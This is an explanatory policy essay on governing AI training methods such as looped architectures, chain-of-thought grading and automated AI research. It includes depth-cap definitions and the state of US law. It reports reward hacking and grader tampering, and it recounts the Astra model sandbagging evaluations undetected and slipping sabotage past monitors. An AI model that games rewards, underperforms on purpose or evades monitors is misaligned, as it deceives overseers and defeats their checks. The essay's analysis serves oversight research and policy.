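# Banning dangerous AI training methods or reviewing them case by case

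## The training methods in dispute and the two ways to govern them

A training method is a way of producing or changing an AI model. The term covers the model's architecture, the training data, the behaviour that training rewards, and who or what runs the process. Much AI regulation concerns what a finished model can do and who may use it for what. Since about 2025, there has been a growing dispute over a few methods that critics consider dangerous in themselves. Some of these critics want governments to ban the methods outright. Others would let developers use them case by case, after an assessment that is more demanding when the estimated risk is higher.

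One reason to examine training methods is that a check at release comes too late for a model that causes trouble inside the company building it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, observed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

### From predicting text to written reasoning

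A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, pretraining, software feeds the model passages of text, and the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The software then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. This reduces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a thousand gives about 6.9. After trillions of fragments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it has not yet been trained to be helpful.

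Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer sets tasks, the model makes many attempts at each, and a scoring procedure grades them. Software then adjusts the model's numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests. This stage accounts for much of the reasoning ability of current models, but it can also teach them to cheat, for instance by tampering with the grading software. Researchers call this reward hacking. The HotNews.ro article *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*, citing an Axios investigation, gives the example of Anthropic, which threw away three days of training on its Claude Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after finding unwanted behaviour. A later internal analysis found problems in more than 10%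 of the model's active training environments, including openings for cheating and badly configured tasks.

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares it to the working that a person jots down during a hard piece of mathematics. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers for each fragment of text they produce. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with some forty signatories from the main AI companies and research institutes, explains that information can get from the later layers back to the earlier ones only by being written as text and read back in as input. A calculation with more steps than the stack can hold therefore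 has to go through the text. People can read that text by default, because pretraining on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary senses.

This is lucky for overseers. When training rewards only the final result, it doesn't directly reward reasoning text that looks acceptable, so the text may reveal things that the answer doesn't. Models that exploited flaws in their rewards or manipulated data have often written beforehand that they would, in phrases like "Let's hack". A second, automated system can read the text and block a suspicious action or pass it to a person. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform monitors that see only a model's actions, and that longer chains are typically easier to monitor.

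A chain of thought is still an incomplete record of a model's reasoning. A model can reason briefly without writing it down, and some harmful acts need almost no reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat reading chains of thought as one safety layer among several, and warn against taking a harmless-looking chain as strong evidence that a model is safe.

The wider concept is monitorability, which is how far overseers can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing and why. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) has a similar definition and adds whether the system is functioning as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-release tests to track the properties that make models monitorable, and found many of them weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. If ordinary growth in capability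 is the cause, a ban on any particular method would preserve less monitorability than its supporters hope, but the case for a rule is stronger if developers' choices of method are responsible.

### Four disputed kinds of method

A developer can grade the chain of thought as well as the answer. The reward might favour shorter reasoning, which is cheaper to run, or valid steps, or an inoffensive tone. Korbak and colleagues allow that such "process supervision" could make models reason more safely and let people supervise tasks whose results are hard to check. The fear is that the model learns to write what the grader rewards while the computation behind its decisions stays the same, so the text is no longer evidence of how it decides. Developers can also create this pressure by accident. If human raters see the reasoning while they score the answer, their reaction to it affects the reward.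 The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, advises in its *Issue Brief* (2026) against training chains of thought to "look nice", all else equal, but grants that future research might favour process supervision even if it somewhat reduces monitorability.

Architectures that let a model reason without writing raise a related worry. In recurrent depth, a model passes internal results through the same layers several times before it produces any text, so it relies less on written notes. Hashim says the technique is commercially attractive because it gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. The dispute became public in September 2026 over OpenAI's Astra model, which reportedly uses the technique. Extreme forms are called "neuralese", meaning reasoning that stays in internal numbers that people cannot reliably interpret. Critics fear that overseers would lose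 their best view of a model's plans, and choosing rewards carefully would not restore it, since the loss comes from the design. The Frontier Model Forum prefers architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning until interpretability, the study of a model's internal numbers, offers comparable insight.

A training method also includes who does the research, and AI systems now do a growing share of it. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, which then do the same. The process is fully autonomous when people no longer direct it. Developers get faster research and can add research labour by buying more computing power. Critics fear that AI systems will become more capable faster than anyone can check them, and that a flaw in one generation will pass into the next without a person having looked. According to HotNews.ro, Alexandr Wang, who runs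 Meta's AI division, warned in November 2026 that decisions over the following year could determine whether people keep control of increasingly autonomous, self-improving systems. His warning is good evidence that insiders are worried, because his own company is competing to develop AI, but it didn't include an estimate of how likely the loss of control is.

The most concrete of the disputed practices is training on hazardous biological data, such as the genomes of dangerous viruses or laboratory results on what makes a pathogen spread more easily. A model trained on this data could help biologists design vaccines or recognise a threatening natural strain early. It could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), nobody can recall them. Because of this risk, the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit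 in California, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, its 2025 model of DNA sequences.

These practices would do harm in different ways, so a policy that suits one may suit the others badly. Training on virology data expands what a malicious user could do with the finished model, so an assessor can at least describe the accident or attack to look for. Grading the chain of thought, or designing models that don't produce one, mainly removes one way to notice problems that have other causes. Automated research gives people less time to notice any problem.

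### Flat bans, graded review and moratoria

A flat ban forbids a whole class of training methods, regardless of the individual case. If a government imposed a flat ban on recurrent depth, the ban would apply equally to a university group with a tiny experimental model and a company with a new flagship product.

Under graded review, each proposed use of a method is assessed, and the requirements increase with the estimated risk. The university group might only have to notify the regulator. The company might have to admit outside testers, show that no safer design would work nearly as well, and accept limits on how it uses the result. Graded review can end in a refusal, and for some methods it might nearly always do so, but unlike under a ban, someone examines the proposal first.

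A moratorium is a ban that ends at a set date or once a stated condition holds. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, one of the bills before Congress, contains both a moratorium and a flat ban. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, and would prohibit superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields. In practice these categories overlap. A moratorium becomes a permanent ban if nobody can meet its condition, and a ban with generous exemptions requires case-by-case review because officials must decide who qualifies.

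A separate choice is whether a rule governs how a model is made, what the finished model must be like, or what people may do with it. Food and drug law has rules of all three kinds. US law bars from food any colour additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. The Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 on that ground in January 2025, although it considered that the effect in rats does not occur in humans. Under a flat ban on an ingredient like this one, the facts of a particular case count for little. For a new medicine, by contrast, the regulator examines trial results for the finished product and licenses it if the benefits outweigh the risks. Prescription rules then control its use.

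For AI, a rule against rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks would govern how developers make models. A requirement that every model pass a given safety test, whatever method produced it, would be an outcome test on the finished model. A rule that a doctor must confirm a model's diagnosis would govern use. American legislators already distinguish between building AI and using it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a June 2026 draft that would override state laws on how developers build models but leave state rules on the use of AI in place. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. It would displace, among other laws, a California statute that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

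Bans and case-by-case review can each apply at any stage. The proposed prohibition of superintelligence, for example, is a flat ban aimed mainly at a kind of finished system, and a developer could breach it by using any method or combination of methods.

### The law in early December 2026

In early December 2026, no US federal law banned a training method or required a licence for one. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, reported that several bills and drafts were in circulation, with no clear consensus on which ideas could reach final legislation. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), one of the drafts would in effect let a federal body ban fully automated AI research. Some states have gone further than Congress. Tam's survey *United States* lists a California law, in force since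 January 2026, that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and an Illinois requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. Such requirements increase disclosure and checking but leave the choice of training method to developers.

The central federal document is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count based on their ability to attack or defend computer systems, not on how developers trained them.

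Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the development or release of new models. Press reports, including The Standard's, have described the order more broadly, as ruling out mandatory licensing before release. The clause only withholds authority for such a requirement, so Congress can still create one by statute. A commentary in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute anyway.

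The arrangement may not be voluntary in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) cites reports that officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also describes de facto licensing, under a framework that the administration had not published by mid-October. If that description is fair, the United States informally reviews finished models, but nothing in these accounts suggests that officials reviewed the methods used to train them.

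A second voluntary agreement reaches somewhat further into how the companies are run. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI firms signed an accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors might well ask how a company trains its models, but none of these milestones refers to a specific training method.

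Lawmakers who want to go beyond such arrangements have to settle several things before they can choose between a ban and a review. One is whether a rule can cover the dangerous method without also covering similar harmless ones, or whether it should instead name a measurable property of the model. Another is how well reviewers can estimate risk. Their miss rate, the share of harmful proposals they wrongly approve, matters little if the worst result is a mediocre product but enormously if the harm is irreversible. Lawmakers need to assess the method's marginal benefit just as carefully, meaning what it yields beyond the best safer alternative, because a ban sacrifices little where a safer design does almost as well. They also have to consider diffuse harm, which is spread over so many developers and years that no single training run clearly causes it, so a case-by-case review could approve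 every run. Ignorance on these points is often an argument for a ban, or at least a moratorium, but a regulator who understands a method too poorly to review it may also struggle to define what the ban forbids.

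## What a rule forbids: a method, a measurable property or an outcome

Officials need a definition to decide who has broken a ban or who must apply for permission under a review. The definition can be too broad and cover harmless projects, or too narrow and miss dangerous ones. An overly broad definition does more harm under a ban, because a ban stops harmless projects entirely, whereas a review delays them and adds to their costs.

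Legislators can define what a rule forbids in three ways. A method definition names a feature of how developers build or train a model, such as a loop in its architecture, and an inspector can establish a breach from the design or training code. A property definition limits a quantity that someone can calculate or measure, such as the computing power used in training. An outcome definition names a result, which may be harm that a system causes or a capability of the finished model.

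### The loop in Astra

On 1 September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, which the company released two days later. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a standards nonprofit, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry" (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*), though that red line was informal.

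Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. Depth here means how much a model can compute before it has to write something down. Hashim points out that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. He argued that OpenAI had used so little of it that the model still needed its written notes. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes him as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

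OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what appeared in its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors.

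It is unclear whether the loop caused this. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that nobody intended this. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, say the cause is unclear but find the public evidence consistent with extra depth being a significant factor. Their paper comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and co-author Ryan Greenblatt was among Astra's first critics. An official enforcing a method definition would need to know only whether the model loops, not whether the loop caused the change.

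### Why ban a loop and not a taller stack?

The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the loop with a toy network of four layers. Normally, data pass through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 once. In the looped version, the output of layer 3 goes back to layer 2 twice, so the path is 1-2-3-2-3-2-3-4. The data get eight steps of processing, although the developer has only four layers to store and train.

An ordinary eight-layer network also gives eight steps, and nobody in this dispute proposes to ban it. It can do anything the looped network can, because its developer could copy the numbers from layers 2 and 3 into the extra layers. The loop therefore gives a model no additional room to hide its reasoning at equal depth. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers' worth of processing, a 100-layer model has to write down intermediate results, which gives overseers a chance to notice. A model that runs its 100 layers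 ten times could finish the plan before writing anything, but so could an ordinary model with 1,000 layers.

One reason to single out the loop anyway is that it adds depth without adding parameters. Each ordinary layer brings more parameters to store and train, which has kept growth in depth slow. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of openly published models has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use at a time. They project that depth will grow about 22% a year if current trends in computing power continue, doubling every three to four years. A developer with a looped design could double depth by running the layers twice.

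Some limits would remain. Each pass through the loop uses computing power that the model could have used to write more text, so at some point extra passes stop being worthwhile. Astral Codex Ten adds that models learn to reason largely from human writing and cannot yet learn to reason at length without it. But these limits come from current training techniques, and researchers are working to remove them.

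The other reason concerns norms. Hashim reports that some critics see any step that weakens monitorability as "crossing the Rubicon", because they want a norm that developers never trade monitorability for performance. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument with an analogy to nuclear weapons. It favors a taboo on all nuclear weapons over a limit on explosive power, even though the smallest nuclear bombs are weaker than the largest conventional ones. The post follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that once countries accept small nuclear weapons, they have no obvious place to draw the next line.

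The post argues that a taboo on depth has the same weakness. Nobody has agreed on a maximum, and companies don't publish how many layers their frontier models have, so nobody can show that a company has gone too far. This is a good objection to Pachocki's defence as it stands, but a regulator could meet it by setting a maximum and requiring disclosure. The post concedes that most technical experts prefer to define the problem by depth and that laws may need thresholds for practical reasons, as anti-doping rules do. The post makes a better case for criticising OpenAI than for writing the ban into law.

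Fear of imitation strengthens the case for a categorical ban. Several of the experts in Kahn's report worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint compares the situation to an arms race, in which each side builds up because it fears falling behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. But he asked for an industry-wide standard with "thoughtful technical specifications", which would have to define the technique more precisely than the word "loop" does.

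The wording is difficult in any case. A rule that forbids only running the same layers repeatedly before writing would cover a 60-layer network that runs twice, although this is no deeper than an ordinary 120-layer network. It would not cover a model that reasons in invented symbols with no human meaning, or one that stores its internal numbers in a memory bank and reads them back later. The LessWrong post argues for a broader definition that covers any recurrence that doesn't pass through natural language, including both of those models. But this definition might also cover Mamba, a design that carries a hidden state from one word to the next, even though a mathematically equivalent calculation can run in parallel with only moderately more depth than a standard transformer.

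### Capping opaque serial depth

A rule aimed at hidden computation could limit it directly. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure, opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an intermediate step that people can interpret.

To calculate it, the three Google DeepMind researchers treat the model as a circuit, in which each gate performs one simple operation on at most two numbers. Gates that can work at the same time count as a single step, so what matters is the longest path from an input to an output. Adding up *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on. Many circuits compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest:

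Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of Length(*P*))

The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this limit, a huge table listing the right output for every input would make almost any model look shallow. The last step is to mark the points that people can interpret, such as the words in a chain of thought, and take the greatest depth between consecutive points.

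The paper's smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a number and applies a simple function, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer takes four steps: one to multiply four values, two to add them and one to apply the function. The output takes one step to multiply and two to add, so the total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives upper bounds from 4,490 steps for the smallest version in the paper to 11,662 for the largest. The length of the text has little effect. The bound for the largest model is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in fragments, so doubling the length adds only 20 steps.

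Unwritten reasoning increases depth far more. A standard transformer that writes 1,000 fragments of reasoning has the depth of a single pass, because people can read each fragment. If the model instead feeds its internal state back to itself 1,000 times, its depth is about 1,000 times greater. If it can store opaque memories, process them further and store them again indefinitely, the architecture sets no limit on depth.

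Under a cap, a developer would submit the planned design and a depth calculation before training. Any valid circuit below the cap would prove compliance, so the developer wouldn't need to find the shallowest possible one, which is generally infeasible. DeepMind's free calculator produces a bound in seconds, about 28% above the figures DeepMind's researchers worked out by hand. On Redwood's version of the measure, no open model with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000. An illustrative cap of 50,000 would allow more than five years of growth at the projected 22% a year. A model with a depth of 10,000 per pass that took 1,000 unwritten steps would exceed that cap, reaching 10 million. Astra would probably comply, if Pachocki's figure is right.

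The number means little until the regulator fixes the rules for counting. For the smallest of those Gemma 3 models, DeepMind's hand calculation gives 4,490, while Redwood's, which allows more powerful gates, gives 1,954. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest that companies with secret designs state a model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public. Pachocki's statement gives a multiple of GPT-4's depth, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design, so outsiders cannot turn his multiple into a number.

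Deciding what counts as interpretable creates even more uncertainty. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, produces text by revising a whole block over several rounds, passing some internal numbers from one round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people cannot interpret those numbers, and at 1.1 times if they can. Under a cap between these two figures, whether the model was legal would depend on an expert judgement about whether the numbers are interpretable.

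Redwood's version replaces much of that judgement with conditions on how the developer made the model. For a point in the computation to count as readable, the model must have first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as prose, code or images. The developer must not have added outputs that lack a human-understandable meaning, or altered the model to treat the words as an encoding of some other kind of data. Officials can check these conditions before any training happens, using the design, the training plan and the intended use.

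However, the measure misses much of what happens later. If reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish, the measure still counts the words as readable. Ordinary training on the chain of thought also leaves the depth unchanged, even if it makes the text misleading, so a cap on depth wouldn't stop developers from grading a model's written reasoning.

A cap on depth also does little to limit hidden computation in groups of models. Suppose many deeply recurrent models that communicate in English switch to exchanging internal numbers that no one can read. Much more computation is then hidden, but depth doesn't capture most of the increase because it measures only the longest chain of steps, and most of the computation runs in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues propose a second measure, the total number of arithmetic operations in any group of models whose communication doesn't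 pass through readable text. They consider the switch to unreadable communication especially worrying because it may be easy to make once deeply recurrent models exist.

The measure also produces false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, runs a small normalising calculation twice in each of its 61 layers, adding 100 steps each time and 12,200 in total. Without these steps, the longest path would be 25% shorter. But each calculation handles only 16 numbers and contains nothing the model has learned, so it cannot hold a hidden plan. Redwood's researchers call this a flaw in their definition and suggest that a company could justify an exception by disclosing a few facts about the calculation.

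### Measuring monitorability itself

A rule could skip these proxies and set a minimum level of monitorability. Officials would measure what they care about, but only after the model exists, and there is no agreement on which tests to use or what score is good enough. Testing how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning is no simpler. Sheffield and colleagues note that a poor result may mean the model lacks an ability or didn't try, and that intensive training to draw the ability out may create it.

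Requiring legible reasoning could backfire, because a developer might comply by rewarding the model for tidy English. That would put pressure on the chain of thought, which many safety researchers want to avoid. The paper leans against such a requirement for this reason, although it allows that light pressure might keep the text readable without making it misleading.

Monitorability can also fall while measured behaviour improves. OpenAI reran more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra would therefore do better than Sol under a rule about behaviour but worse under one about monitorability. The improvement is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on the models' written reasoning, Astra could have received fewer of them partly because it tends to write down less that would incriminate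 it.

### Defining the danger by its result

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Some campaigners who want to ban it define it instead as anything AI companies build that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects that a rule whose only test is a catastrophe cannot apply until the catastrophe has happened, and that after an extinction nobody would be left to enforce it.

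Courts often apply vague definitions, and the essay argues that this works because society survives their mistakes. A wrong verdict on whether a killing was murder or manslaughter is tragic, but the harm is limited. Vague rules also encourage companies to go as close to the line as they can, as multinationals do with tax law, and a ban on extinction-level technology that companies mostly avoid would be of little use. The essay predicts that an AGI ban would resemble the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act, which it says target the sale and use of certain systems rather than their development, with fines as the main penalty.

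The objection is decisive against a rule that applies only after harm occurs. It is weaker against a rule that uses the words "could lead to", since an official can judge a risk in advance, as safety inspectors do. But someone would then have to estimate how likely each system is to cause a catastrophe, so the ban would depend on the same expert risk assessment as a review, without the procedure for carrying it out.

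The lawyer would prefer to prohibit precursors, and cites nuclear controls, which use figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The comparison is loose, because international inspectors use those quantities to plan their checks, not as limits below which a country may build a bomb. Still, the figures show how a precise number can help inspectors decide where to look.

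The essay's examples of precursors in AI are capabilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself autonomously, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. Companies already use capability thresholds. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI tightened isolation, encrypted saved versions of the model and extended monitoring before releasing it. A flat ban with the same threshold would have made the release illegal. The proposed prohibition of superintelligence also rests partly on a capability threshold.

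Capability is much more closely tied to the danger than a loop is, but testers can only measure it once a model exists. Testing interim versions during training shortens this delay but doesn't remove it. The tests also depend on the model performing as well as it can. Astra's underperformance went undetected, and although Astra had been instructed to underperform, this suggests that a capability threshold may fail with the most capable systems.

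Computing power is much easier to check. A developer can estimate it before training, at roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment of text, and chips and electricity bills provide evidence of its use. The lawyer expects policymakers to choose it for that reason, but calls it a blunt proxy that companies will learn to work around. A cap on computing power could also encourage recurrent depth, the architecture that worries overseers. Studies cited by Kahn found that looped transformers, which use recurrent depth, can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If those savings extend to training, a cap would give developers a reason to adopt them.

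### When does AI research by AI become recursive self-improvement?

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Some safety researchers were horrified because they took this as a sign of recursive self-improvement. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, replied that month in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argued in his essay *Iron Makes Iron* that the term covers two different things.

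Ball calls recursion weak when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers use software to write software. He calls recursion strong when a technology can autonomously plan and develop its successor, which he thinks has never happened. Ball opposes a ban on weak recursion but supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development.

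He applies the distinction to METR's finding by asking who chose the tasks. If human researchers chose them to meet goals set by human managers, the doubling is evidence only of weak recursion. He adds that METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, but there has also been enormous growth in the computing power that Anthropic's existing models use to write code and analyse experiments for its research. Spending may therefore explain a good deal of the faster progress.

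A ban on using AI to develop AI would forbid too much. It would outlaw a practice that has been normal in the field for years, and it would cover AI systems that monitor other systems, strengthen a company's security or help researchers interpret a model. Ball says every frontier company's safety strategy depends on such uses. His employer would benefit from the freedom he defends, but the examples are sound.

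Strong recursion is harder to turn into a rule than the essay suggests. Ball defines it by what a technology *can* do, while the law he supports would govern who is in control. A company whose model could design its successor unaided, but whose staff still make every important decision, would breach a ban on the capability and comply with a requirement for human control. At another company, managers might approve AI-written research plans that nobody there fully understands, and an official reading the approvals would find nothing wrong. Ball wants control "not just in name but in actual fact", so officials would have to find out whether staff really choose the goals, understand the results and can stop a training run.

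A ban limited to strong recursion would also leave out part of the danger. Ball accepts that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the coming year than anyone has yet seen, which would increase risks in areas such as cryptography and biomedicine. To address these risks, he recommends audits, disclosure of incidents and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access like an employee's. Critics who mainly worry that capabilities will advance faster than safety checks have little reason to be satisfied with a rule that depends on who set the tasks. A limit on the rate of progress would address that concern more directly, but METR could measure the doubling only after it had happened, and its cause is still disputed.

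### What officials can check before training

The definitions that fit the danger most closely tend to be the hardest to apply in advance.

| What the rule forbids | Harmless cases it covers | Dangerous cases it leaves out | Can officials check before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running layers in a loop without writing | Looped models no deeper than ordinary ones | Very deep ordinary models; reasoning in invented symbols | Yes, from the design |
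| Opaque serial depth above a cap | Long chains of trivial arithmetic | Misleading reasoning text; much of the hidden work in groups of models | Yes, if the limit also covers later use |
| Monitorability below a minimum | Less readable models that are safe for other reasons | Models that hide their reasoning from the tests | No |
| A dangerous capability | Capable models under tight control | Models that underperform in tests | No, but testing can begin during training |
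| Training compute above a cap | Large models with safe uses | Efficient but opaque models | Yes, from the training plan |
| Causing a catastrophe | None | Every dangerous model, until the harm occurs | No |
| Any use of AI to develop AI | Monitoring and safety research | Dangerous models that people build unaided | Yes, from the research plan |
| Strong recursion | Possibly, capable systems under real human control | Very rapid progress that people still direct | Only in part; control has to be observed |

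The condition on later use matters for depth because some looped models can vary the number of passes. A model could satisfy the cap when its developer submits the design and exceed it months later if an operator lets it run more passes. Officials would have to limit the number of passes during use as well as during training.

Rough definitions do less harm when they trigger a review than when they trigger a ban. If a depth limit wrongly covers DeepSeek's arithmetic, a review lets the company explain the calculation and continue, but a flat ban doesn't unless it includes exemptions. A rough definition is good enough for a ban only when the method is so far from ordinary practice that measurement errors hardly matter. The arithmetic in DeepSeek-V4-Pro inflates its depth by about a third, whereas a model that reasons through 1,000 unwritten steps is 1,000 times deeper. A legislator could ban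 the second kind of design without knowing exactly where to draw the line. Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, so it is too close to ordinary models for a ban that imprecise. For automated research, no agreed measure shows a comparable gap between a company that uses AI heavily and one that has handed over control.

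## Graded review: how permission for a training method would be decided

Suppose a company has a language model with 100 layers and wants its successor to run through all the layers four times before writing each fragment of text. The company expects better answers to hard problems, but the successor would do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A ban on this technique, called recurrent depth, would end the project, while graded review would let the company apply for permission. No US regulator reviews training methods this way, so the steps below come from proposals and from licensing in other industries.

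### From advance notice to approval

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a government could introduce a permit system in stages. At first, developers would notify the government of any planned training run that would use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. As models became more capable and the risks grew, developers would also have to submit a risk assessment before starting a run. Belfield suggests a safety case, which is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those required for nuclear power plants. It would set out the capabilities and risks the developer expects, its security measures and its testing plans. Independent assessors could comment on it. In the last stage, developers would need a regulator's approval before starting a run, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological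 experiments.

Approval to train a model would not include permission to release it. Belfield adds another review before release, when regulators could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) also consider separate permissions for training a model, publishing its weights and letting customers use it online. They cite US nuclear regulation as one precedent, under which a reactor needs both a construction permit and an operating licence.

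Belfield's trigger is the size of the training run. It would not distinguish the looped model from an ordinary model trained with the same computing power, so a review of training methods needs a different trigger.

### Which projects need review, and how strict it is

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) contains a possible trigger for review. Redwood wants AI companies to share evidence about monitorability regularly, perhaps every six months, and potentially also whenever a new architecture or training method produces a near-frontier model with much greater opaque serial depth. A near-frontier model is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Internal prototypes count too, partly because a company can abandon a bad design more easily early on. Redwood asks companies only to disclose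 this evidence, but a law could use the same trigger to require a permit.

Officials would have to infer the planned model's capability from its computing power, but they can calculate the depth from the design. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation:

Depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers the model uses to represent each fragment of text, and *S* is the number of fragments in the text. Both logarithms are rounded up to whole numbers. If the company's model has 100 layers, a *d* of 16,384 and room for about a million fragments, one pass has a depth of 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300, and four passes have a depth of 37,200. That is more than twice the depth of any openly published model with a written chain of thought, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if a secret design were that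 deep.

Suppose that, for near-frontier models, the law requires only notice up to a depth of 17,000, an outside assessment up to 50,000, and a regulator's approval above that. The company would need an outside assessment. If it wanted ten passes, the depth would be 93,000 and it would need approval. These boundaries are invented, and any real ones would be somewhat arbitrary, but a company can calculate the depth itself and know in advance which requirement applies.

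The company might argue for a milder tier by saying that people can read what its model passes from one loop to the next. Google DeepMind's study of DiffusionGemma, the model that revises a block of text over several rounds, gives an idea of the evidence the company would need. Between rounds, DiffusionGemma passes on a weighted blend of candidate words for each position. When the researchers cut the blend down to a few of the most probable words, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then examined these words on 800 prompts from real users. When they kept only words above a set probability, most were early guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one, but when they always kept eight words, many made no sense to a reader.

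The researchers also checked how much monitors could learn from DiffusionGemma's outputs and found it about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model. If the words passed between rounds are counted as readable, nearly all of DiffusionGemma's extra depth disappears. In a tiered system, such evidence could move a model from the strictest tier to a much milder one.

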